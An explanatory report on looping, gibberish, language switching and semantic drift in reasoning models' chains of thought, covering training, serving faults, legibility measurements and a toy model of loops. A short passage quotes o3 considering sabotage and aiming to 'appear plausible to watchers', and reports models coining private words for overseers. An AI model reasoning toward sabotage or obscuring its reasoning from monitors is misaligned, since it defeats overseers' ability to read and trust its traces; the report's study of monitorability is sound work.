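# Looping and gibberish in the chains of thought of reasoning models: causes, and whether the text does any work

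## What do looping and gibberish look like, and how are reasoning models trained?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, or trace for short. Most traces read like a student talking through a problem, restating the question, trying something, checking it, and trying something else. But some traces repeat one sentence until the model reaches its length limit, fill up with unrelated words, or use a familiar word in a sense no reader would guess. The answer that follows is often fluent. Developers and outside evaluators read traces partly to catch a model doing something it should not, and text that nobody can follow is little help with that. It is also unclear whether such text does anything for the model.

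### Five kinds of odd text

Verbatim loops are the easiest to recognise. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a problem from a high-school mathematics contest. The task was to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words, put the words in alphabetical order, and find the probability that the last one contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept returning to how a single word is formed, and finally got permanently stuck repeating a block of sentences like "Therefore, the word is the same as the pair sorted". Each sentence is good English and more or less true, but the model made no progress. Earlier in the same trace, it had repeatedly restated the same fact in different words, which Pipis and colleagues describe as looping semantically. A reader skimming that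 stretch could mistake it for careful checking.

Random gibberish, or "token soup", doesn't have to repeat anything, and it can contain usable pieces. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes a DeepSeek-R1 trace on a chemistry question about how many products a certain reaction can give: "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one, different fates". These words don't form a sentence that could be decoded, but the line goes on to "answer a 2", and the trace settles on 2.

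Clipped shorthand is milder. Jose also quotes a trace about a programming task: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The small grammatical words are missing, but a programmer could expand it into full sentences without much trouble.

Some traces switch language in mid-sentence. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence about a user's mood in a text of 120,000 tokens and asked R1 to find it. The trace began in English, switched to Chinese at "When will the user start# 单例模式", and continued with a tutorial on the singleton pattern, a way of organising Java programs. The Chinese is well formed, but the tutorial has nothing to do with the question. Other switches are less disruptive. A commenter under *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation for its coding model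 GPT-5.3-Codex, where non-English words often replace English ones but the sentence still makes sense to a bilingual reader.

The hardest form to spot is a familiar word used in a private sense. While considering sabotage during a test, OpenAI's model o3 wrote: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) takes "watchers" to mean humans who might be reading the trace. The grammar and spelling are normal, and some of 1a3orn's readers found the word unremarkable too, since anyone writing down their thoughts might suppose that somebody will read them. The private sense shows only across many traces. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also used "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever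 might be grading or overseeing them, and "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find such words. The gradual movement of meanings away from ordinary usage during training is called semantic drift.

Real traces mix these forms. The o3 fragment "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage" repeats itself, seems to make no sense, and may also contain words with a private meaning. It is still useful to distinguish the forms, because what causes a loop may not explain why a word's meaning has drifted.

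### From tokens to traces

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this process thousands of times produces the entire trace.

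Temperature controls how random the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at 2 roughly 47, 33 and 19. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 per cent. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and OpenThinker3-1.5B produced the loop about sorted pairs under this setting. At high temperatures the model chooses unlikely tokens more often, including bad ones. So the same model can write quite different traces at different temperatures.

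Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so the text in a trace can help the model in two ways. The model can use the content, as when it writes down an intermediate sum and uses it three lines later. It can also benefit from the additional pass through the network that comes with each token, regardless of the text's content.

Chains of thought began as a prompting technique around 2022, when researchers found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers to hard problems. Reasoning models are trained to do this without being asked. Marjanović and colleagues describe a regular pattern in R1's traces. The model defines the problem, works through it to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer one or more times, and then gives a final answer. Asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 of blue and half that much white, R1 gets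 3 on its first pass. It then checks whether "half that much" could refer to something else, rereads the question, considers another reading and returns to 3. Marjanović and colleagues call going back over earlier reasoning "rumination". A little of it may catch errors, but it also means that repetition is an ordinary part of these traces and that there is no sharp line between a thorough check and a loop.

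### The usual order of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underlying R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not consistently respond to a question by answering it.

Some developers add mid-training, which continues training on a narrower selection of material, often including reasoning traces from earlier models. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the outputs the developer wants. The model still learns by predicting text, putting more probability on each successive token of an example, so it picks up the example's wording and manner along with its substance. If another model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to reason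 this way, from the traces of a larger model.

In outcome-reward training, the model makes its own attempts at a problem instead of imitating a supplied text. A program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Many papers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Safety training usually comes late and uses more examples, rewards or both to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and behave acceptably in other ways. Developers skip, repeat and combine stages, so this order is a rough guide to any particular model.

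This report often refers to four models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 was fine-tuned on readable traces before reinforcement learning began. QwQ is a downloadable reasoning model from the Qwen Team, and its 32-billion-parameter version was the teacher model for OpenThinker3-1.5B. The fourth is o3, from OpenAI. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before answering. Newer models have overtaken all four, but researchers have read and published a good deal of what these four wrote.

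*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company prepared readable traces for R1's first round of fine-tuning. It sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more following those examples, and people checked the results. The company wanted a first-person voice because users like it, so R1 writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek-AI warns that this vivid style reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The company then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Next it went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, and applied more reinforcement learning, which also covered helpfulness and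 safety.

### What outcome-reward training scores

R1-Zero is the clearest case because DeepSeek-AI published its reward, which is very simple. The reward has two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part depends on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer, or whether the code for a programming problem passes a set of tests. The format part requires the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers and its answer after them. Nothing in the reward depends on what the model writes between the markers. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left this out because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back, and it wanted to see what the model would find by itself.

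Outcome-reward training scores the answer and does not directly reward a readable trace. In the robe example, an output that works through the fibre in plain English and answers 3 would earn the same reward as one that puts forty random words between the markers and answers 3. If either output scores better than other attempts at the same question, training makes all of it more likely, including the trace.

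The reward can still favor clear working indirectly, if clear working leads to right answers more often than muddled working does. It also discourages endless loops, because DeepSeek-AI capped R1-Zero's outputs at 32,768 tokens, later at 65,536, and a model still repeating itself at the cap has given no answer to score. Gibberish that ends before the cap doesn't have this problem, since the model can still give an answer. The training objective also included a small penalty, separate from the reward, on how far the model's probabilities moved from those of a reference copy (measured by KL divergence). This penalty limits changes in wording somewhat, but DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the wording could still drift gradually.

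Some stages of R1's later training scored the trace. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. In the last stage, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while the safety reward model scored the entire response, including the reasoning. A "reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning" may therefore have had its traces scored at several points in training or not at all, and for most commercial models outsiders do not know which.

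### Where the text came from, who can read it, and whether the model uses it

A strange trace raises three questions: what produced it, whether a reader can follow it, and whether the model uses it. These need separate answers, though people tend to answer them all at once. Unreadable text isn't necessarily a private code the model has invented, or junk, though readers often conclude one or the other. A line of shorthand that most readers can't follow may contain exactly the intermediate result the model needs. Readable text can also be unused. For example, R1's third check of the phrase "half that much" is easy to follow but may have contributed nothing to the answer 3. The function of a phrase can change during training, so knowing how it got into the traces early on doesn't tell us what it does at the end.

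Whether a trace is legible depends on who reads it. For example, only readers who know Chinese can follow the Chinese tutorial in R1's trace. Legibility can also change as a reader gains experience. Jose points out that a monitor would pick up on "watchers" only after seeing the word in other traces.

Use is the hardest of these ideas to define. 1a3orn distinguishes whether odd text is useful from whether it is reasoning, using the example of a person who is stuck on a problem and goes for a walk, which helps but is not reasoning. A long run of nonsense might help a model in a similar way, by pushing a stale line of argument further back in the context. Tokens without content, such as a row of dots, might help by allowing more computation before the answer. In either case, the text would carry no information the model needs.

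Gibberish may also matter in a weaker sense. If a model's traces contained gibberish during training, it may do worse without it merely because the cleaned-up trace is unfamiliar. Jose's post suggested that unreadable tokens could be "vestigially useful" by prompting passes through the network in which the real reasoning happens. Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the term "vestigial reasoning", objected in a comment that he had meant text of no use at all to the trained model, although he allowed that removing such text could confuse it. If deleting the gibberish from a trace makes the answer worse, that result alone doesn't show whether the gibberish was a hidden code, allowed extra computation, or was just something the model was used to.

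## How often do reasoning models write unreadable text?

The chemistry trace about "Mom" and "base abstracts" comes from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, in which Jose tried to count such traces. He gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems in biology, chemistry and physics, and removed the answer choices to make them harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models from Anthropic. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models distilled from R1, which Jose classed as non-reasoning models even though distillation had taught them to write traces.

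Jose cut each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per trace, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each chunk for illegibility, with 1 meaning clear text. In his excerpts from R1, text graded 3 is condensed but readable. Text graded 5 has a stray word in an otherwise sensible sentence, as in "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where "benz Sibelius" should be "benzyne". Jose found text graded above 5 hard to monitor, such as the line about "Mom", which got an 8.

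On this scale, R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78 and the two distilled models about 3.3. Every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes wrote illegible traces, and Jose guessed that R1 and QwQ were fairly legible about half the time. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, almost never wrote illegible text, which Jose took as a sign that reinforcement learning caused the illegible text in R1. Model size made little difference. Traces usually began clearly and got worse towards the end, and harder questions led to worse traces. The models always returned to readable prose for the final answer.

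### The same model on another host

The R1 figures did not replicate. R1 is an open-weight model, so any company with enough hardware can run it. Jose used it through OpenRouter, which passes requests to such companies, and a host called Targon handled the R1 requests behind his main figures. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) reports having used R1 a lot through OpenRouter and found its GPQA traces long but fluent throughout. Targon had stopped offering R1 by then, so nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on a host called Novita and kept everything else the same, including the first 100 questions, three attempts at each, and GPT-4o as the judge.

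| | R1 on Targon (Jose's data) | R1 on Novita (nostalgebraist's data) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three traces from Novita scored 5, and none scored higher. The Targon percentages in the table come from nostalgebraist's recount of Jose's published data. Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of traces scored 7 or more, and nostalgebraist could not explain the discrepancy. Novita's figure is far below both counts.

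A second attempt to reproduce the gibberish also failed. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes running Jose's code on R1 and finding nothing garbled. The worst trace in the new data, with a score of 5, is a long attempt to work out the structure of a molecule. It goes back and forth over which groups point up and which point down, but in ordinary English. The post also rules out a change in GPT-4o between the two experiments as the explanation, because GPT-4o gave Jose's original traces largely the same scores when it graded them a second time.

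Both re-runs used Novita, so they don't show how R1 behaves on other hosts. On a first try, nostalgebraist let OpenRouter choose the host, and some requests went to Microsoft's Azure. Azure often returned an empty final answer, apparently because R1 had used up its token allowance before finishing the trace. Three hosts offered nominally the same model, but each returned a noticeably different kind of output.

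### How a server can produce token soup

The text a user receives depends on the host's software as well as the model's weights, because the software computes the token scores and uses them to sample each token. If the arithmetic goes wrong at either step, or the server uses a higher temperature than the user requested, tokens that should almost never appear start to appear. In nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured R1 servers occasionally produce text that looks almost like tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

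Even a model's own developer can misconfigure the servers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a misconfiguration that the company rolled out to some of its Claude servers on August 25, 2025. A change meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters back, or obvious syntax errors. The model had not changed, but someone who saw only the output could easily have blamed its training for the stray characters.

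Long traces are much more exposed to this kind of fault than short answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a server corrupts one token in 2,000 at random. The chance of at least one bad token in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{n},$$

which is about 14 per cent for a reply of 300 tokens and over 99 per cent for a trace of 10,000. The model then has to continue from the bad token as if it had meant to write it, which makes the next odd token more likely. A fault like this would make traces worse towards the end and worse on hard questions, where traces run longer. It would also hardly touch a model such as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a long trace before its answer. Jose reported all three patterns, and they are compatible with a bad server as well as with something R1 learned in training.

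The clean final answers fit a server fault less well. According to nostalgebraist, gibberish from bad servers can spread into the answer too, whereas Jose's models became fully coherent again as soon as the trace ended. The arithmetic suggests that a short answer may often escape a new error, but R1 would still have to recover from the thousands of characters of nonsense just before it. It may be able to, since it was trained on many fluent answers. Still, nostalgebraist inferred a fault at Targon from the outputs and did not identify a specific one.

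### Why the fp8 label doesn't settle it

Jose had noticed before publication that some hosts returned clean R1 traces. He recalled that OpenRouter marked those hosts as serving a quantized R1, so he trusted the others. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits per number, which saves memory but loses some precision. On this view, the clean traces came from a degraded copy of R1, and the gibberish was the original model's actual output.

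However, the configuration file for Jose's main R1 run specifies "targon/fp8", and fp8 is itself a quantized format with 8 bits per number. Novita also served R1 at fp8, so as far as nostalgebraist could tell, the two hosts had the same nominal precision but very different output.

Two hosts that both advertise fp8 can still convert the weights differently, compress different parts of the computation, run different software on different chips, or wrap the user's question in a different template. Any of these can change the model's output probabilities. The label is therefore a poor guide to whether a host runs the model properly, and testing how well the model performs on that host is a better check.

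R1 was more accurate on Novita, where 28.8 per cent of its answers were incorrect, than on Targon, where 40.3 per cent were. Damage is unlikely to make a model better at graduate-level science, so Targon's copy is much more likely to have been damaged than Novita's, which produced the clean traces. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can now compare either host with an official version.

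The accuracy evidence is a bit weaker than the headline gap suggests. The share of fully correct answers differs by only four points, which could be chance with a few hundred answers per host. Most of the gain came from answers that moved from "incorrect" to "partially correct", a distinction that a model had to judge. The difference of more than eleven points in incorrect answers is harder to attribute to chance.

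The gap is widest on the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility. On these questions, 78 per cent of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's. This comparison makes Novita look somewhat better than it is, because selecting questions where Targon's run went badly also selects for some bad luck on Targon's part. Novita's 48 per cent is also far above its overall error rate, so these questions were hard for R1 on both providers.

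### What Jose concedes

Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing". He accepted that bad hosts had contaminated his results and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested the model's abilities on different hosts to see which served it properly, instead of going by OpenRouter's labels. He also said that a subset of the results would have made a mildly interesting blog post.

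He still sees some value in his tests of whether models make use of the unreadable text, and he thinks the results for the Qwen models depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of it. He also disputed how much the accuracy gap proves, because gibberish could help a model somewhat and still be worse than clear reasoning. A host that returns clear traces would then score higher even though the gibberish helped. On this point nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that the claim had only been that gibberish did not help R1 do better than it could in legible text.

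Jose's hunch about the Qwen models has some support. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* repeated the experiment with QwQ and found illegibility scores about as high as Jose's, possibly higher, so the QwQ result reproduces, unlike the R1 result. The high scores alone don't show whether QwQ's text is gibberish.

R1-Zero is harder to check because no public service offers it any more and running it privately is expensive. Its average was the highest of the four in Jose's table for the DeepSeek and QwQ models, but the doubts about R1's host make that figure hard to trust. DeepSeek had to filter mixed languages and repetition out of R1-Zero's traces, which is better evidence that they were often messy, though it doesn't show how often they were nonsense. Bad third-party hosts can't explain every report of this kind, because OpenAI runs its closed models itself, and the outside evaluators Apollo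 Research and METR have seen incomprehensible fragments in those models' traces too.

### What an illegibility score measures

Even with a good host, a high score from GPT-4o doesn't necessarily mean that a trace is gibberish. A chemist might have no trouble reading the three Novita traces that scored 5. GPT-4o's explanation for one mentions notation that could confuse readers who don't know SMILES, a standard way of writing molecules as strings of characters. Its explanation for another mentions a convoluted process of naming a chemical, and for the third, repetitive explanations.

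The QwQ traces include more high scores to examine, and *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports several checks on them. Other models graded the same traces with Jose's prompt and disagreed substantially with GPT-4o. The second grading of the R1 traces showed that GPT-4o is consistent with itself, but another judge would have produced a different average, so it is risky to read much into a threshold such as 5 or 7.

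QwQ often switches to Chinese. GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of the non-English passages and rated almost all of them coherent in context. Yet traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score, and GPT-4o often listed the change of language as a reason for the score. Traces full of "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" also scored worse, although a reader can follow repeated changes of direction.

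These checks rely on searches for telltale words and on another language model's assessment, and nobody has yet published human judgments of the same traces. They also show only correlations, and a hard question could plausibly cause both more indecision and more real nonsense. Still, they make the QwQ average of 3.78 hard to interpret. The score probably reflects some Chinese text and some indecision, and we don't know how much of the text would be unreadable even to a bilingual chemist.

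The post found no association between higher illegibility scores and repetition, which it measured by how often traces reused the same runs of three to five words and how far a compression program could shrink the text. A trace could therefore loop for pages and still get a good grade from this judge, so we can learn very little from Jose's figures about how common looping is.

### Measurements by other methods

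Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got very different numbers for some of the same models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from hard tasks, including GPQA-Diamond, on a scale from 0 (total gibberish) to 4 (text that the person who asked the question could easily follow). R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum, Qwen3 235B 97.3% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B 99.7%. No trace scored below 2.

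The judge could detect gibberish. When Emmons and colleagues deliberately spoiled good traces, for instance by encoding them, translating them into an invented language or swapping words for nonsensical ones, the scores fell to between zero and half of the maximum. The rubric also takes marks off a trace that isn't in the language of the question, even if it is fluent. R1's occasional Chinese therefore counted against it, but it still scored above 99.

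But these averages cover only questions that the model answered correctly, because the team wanted to find out whether reasoning is transparent when it succeeds. In Jose's data from Targon, 42 of the 60 most garbled R1 traces ended in an incorrect answer, so the same filter would have removed most of the gibberish. The scores also depend on the judge. R1's average fell to 97.8 and Qwen3's to 93.6 when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Pro. The figures are good evidence that R1 can reason through hard problems in readable text, which agrees with the Novita run, but weaker evidence about how often it writes something unreadable.

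A larger measurement from 2026 drops the search for gibberish altogether. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They showed two small models the first 2 per cent of a trace, then 4 per cent, and so on, and checked each time whether the small model could reach the right answer. If $\mu_T(x)$ is the small models' average accuracy after the first $x$ per cent of model $T$'s traces, the main score is the average over all the checkpoints $X_T$:

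$$\text{FOTU}(T)=\frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{x\in X_T}\mu_T(x).$$

The name is short for first-order transfer utility. A trace does well if a weaker reader can make use of it early on.

By this measure, Kimi K2 Thinking's traces were the most helpful of the 12 models' to a small model reading along. R1 and QwQ, two of the models that Jose's judge marked down, came third and fourth. GPT-OSS-120B came eleventh, although its traces are almost perfectly legible by the DeepMind rubric. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that concise traces tend to skip steps that a weaker reader needs. "Legible" means different things in these studies, so rankings from one don't carry over to another.

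The transfer scores don't show how common gibberish is. They come only from problems that all the large models solved, which are presumably the easier ones, and a trace with a few lines of gibberish could still help a small model a lot. As a rough measure of repetition, the study counts a sentence as redundant if it is very close in meaning to an earlier one. Between 16 and 31 per cent of the sentences in traces from R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ were redundant. Much of this may be the rechecking that these models do on most problems.

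### Telling a model's own gibberish from a serving fault

Anyone who finds gibberish in the traces of an open-weight model can do a few cheap checks before blaming its training.

1. Send the same questions to several hosts, including the developer's own service if it still offers the model. Gibberish that disappears on another host probably came from the first one. It helps to spread the requests over separate sessions as well. Anthropic found during another of its faults that a user whose request had reached a bad server was likely to be sent back to the same one.

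2. Measure accuracy on each host, using a standard benchmark in its standard form so that published scores are comparable. Jose's version of GPQA, without answer choices, can show that one host does worse than another, but not whether either matches what the developer reported. A host where the model scores clearly below its published level is a bad place to study its traces.

3. Record the temperature, the token limit, the quantization label and the host that actually answered each request. Some of Jose's data lack the name of the host, which makes them hard to reinterpret now. Temperature deserves a test of its own, since Jose noticed that a low setting reduced the gibberish. The developer's recommended settings are a sensible place to start.

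4. Read the final answers. Token soup in both the trace and the answer suggests a server fault, because a broken sampler has no reason to spare the answer. But it isn't proof. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes small R1-distilled models that learned to write nonsense during training at a high temperature, and they garbled their answers too. One of them solved a sum about walnut trees and then introduced the result with "absl answer". In that project, odd tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" kept turning up in separate training runs. A vocabulary of favourite nonsense words that stays the same from host to host is a good sign that the model learned them.

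## Why do reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves?

Language models looped well before they wrote chains of thought. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the openings of web pages to continue for up to 200 tokens each. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, 73.66 per cent of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28 per cent of the human-written texts. Random sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities reduced the rate to 0.22 per cent, but the text became incoherent. For example, the continuation of a news item about stranded whales mentioned a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda".

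Always choosing the most likely word produces bad text that no person would write. Holtzman and colleagues point out that writers avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary prose regularly includes words that are somewhat unlikely under the model. They also found that each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, the probability of another repetition went up. This held for nearly every phrase they tried, including phrases picked at random.

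By 2023 the problem had mostly gone away in chatbots. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute this largely to the training data. They sorted text collections by how often pairs of words recurred within a passage, and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive portions repeated themselves more, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. Chatbots are trained on instructions paired with answers, which tend to be short and varied. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one such set, the share of repeated word pairs in its output fell from about 48 to 15 per cent. A second set in the same format, but with text about twice as repetitive, raised the share to 54 per cent, so the question-and-answer format did not cause the improvement. Larger models also repeated themselves less,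 but the gains tapered off beyond about 7 billion parameters.

Reasoning traces put repetition back into the training data because they restate the question, recheck sums and start again. Pipis and colleagues found that the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen models rarely looped, while reasoning models from the same families often did.

### Loop rates by model and temperature

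For a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pipis and colleagues ran nine reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

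The threshold is strict to avoid false alarms. When the team counted any sequence of 10 that appeared 10 times, the rate for QwQ rose from 4 to 49 per cent, but nearly all the extra cases they read were harmless repetition, such as an algebraic expression that the model had good reason to keep writing. The drawback is that a trace can restate one idea in new words for pages without counting as a loop.

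These are the rates under greedy decoding:

| Model | How it learned to reason | Responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | imitating R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | imitating R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitating R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | imitating R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | imitating QwQ | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | imitating QwQ | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 4% |
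| Phi-4-reasoning | imitating o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | imitating o3-mini, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. Within each family, the smaller models looped more. Harder problems also led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13 per cent at the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems because they more often found the answer and prepared to present it. At that point they often repeated lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens.

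OpenThinker3-1.5B loops roughly seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ. If it had learned QwQ's traces perfectly, it would loop about as often as QwQ does, so copying the teacher's loops can't explain the difference. Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from errors in learning, meaning places where the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's.

They checked this on the problem about pairing the letters A to L. They cut OpenThinker3's trace just before its final loop and had each model continue from there five times with greedy decoding. OpenThinker3 looped every time, while QwQ never looped and reached the right answer in one of its two distinct continuations. They then sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether they contained any of the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found an insight in 34 of QwQ's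 continuations and in 1 of OpenThinker3's.

The teacher does much worse if it takes over after the loop has begun. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) cut students' traces off 200 tokens into a loop and had the teacher continue them. With greedy decoding, the teacher continued the loop in 93 per cent of cases. Pipis and colleagues saw the same thing when they gave QwQ a trace that was already stuck. So a better model is less likely to enter a loop, but it's often no better at getting out once the repeated text is in its context.

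### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues built a small problem in which they could list every step a model might take and say exactly how likely the teacher was to take each one, which nobody can do for a real proof. Five paths lead out of a hub, each to a different place, and a single road connects a separate starting point to the hub. The model receives a list of all the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out a walk from the start to the goal. The labels change every time, so the model can't memorise the answer.

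The training walks imitate a trace that sometimes makes progress and sometimes starts over. At each point, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the starting point from the question. Most forward steps are also easy because only one forward move is possible. But at the hub, the model must work out which of five paths ends at the goal, and transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are known to learn this poorly from next-token training.

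A student that can't tell the five paths apart still knows that the walk goes forward 70 per cent of the time. The best it can do is to share that 70 per cent equally. More generally, let the teacher take the easy step with probability $p$ and the right hard step with probability $1-p$, and let the student be unable to tell the right step from $n-1$ others. Training adjusts the student's probabilities, $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the hard ones, to minimise the average loss

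$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i .$$

The minimum is at $q_0=p$ and $q_i=(1-p)/n$, so the easy step keeps its full probability while the hard step's probability is split evenly among $n$ indistinguishable paths. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step whenever $p>(1-p)/n$. With $p=0.3$, this happens when there are at least three such paths.

With five paths, each gets $0.7/5=0.14$, less than half the 0.3 that jumping back gets. The temperature formula turns these into the following probabilities at the hub:

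| Temperature | Student jumps back | Student takes the right path | Perfect learner jumps back | Perfect learner takes the right path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

At a temperature of 1, the student takes a path onward from the hub on 70 per cent of its visits. At 0.1, it does so about once in 400 visits, and otherwise goes back to the start and returns to the hub with the same odds. The perfect learner, by contrast, heads for the goal more directly as the temperature falls. A lower temperature makes a model's most likely step even more likely, which causes loops here only because the student's most likely step is the wrong one.

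Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, though the model doesn't weigh risks. The trace about sorted pairs of letters looks like a real case of it. Restating how a word is formed is always a plausible next sentence, but the sentence that would advance the solution is one of many that a small model can't tell apart.

A real transformer can take the whole history of the walk into account, so it needn't behave like this simple student. The team trained one with about 85 million parameters, and it did mostly bounce between the start and the hub. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.48 per cent of cases, worse than the 20 per cent it would have got by guessing a path. With shorter paths, which make the right turn easier to learn, the looping disappeared. It came back when the team shrank the network on a version of that easier task: under greedy decoding a 12-layer model didn't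 loop, a 2-layer model returned to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer model about 53 times. This matches the pattern in the real model families, where smaller models loop more. (Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after a reader spotted a fault in the training code, so earlier versions of the paper give different figures.)

### Mistakes that recur

Loops can also arise without a hard step. In another version of the task, the training walk picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a 20 per cent chance at every visit to the start. The trained model comes within a few percentage points of this, but it tends to make the same errors on each visit. If it slightly favours the second path the first time, it will probably favour it again the next time.

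Greedy decoding turns that slight preference into a fixed choice. On average the model went down its most-visited path almost 12 times per walk, and it reached the goal in only 44 per cent of cases. Copying what it had just done can't be the whole explanation, because the model's second choice, which greedy decoding never acts on, stayed the same between consecutive visits 60 per cent of the time, much more often than chance would produce.

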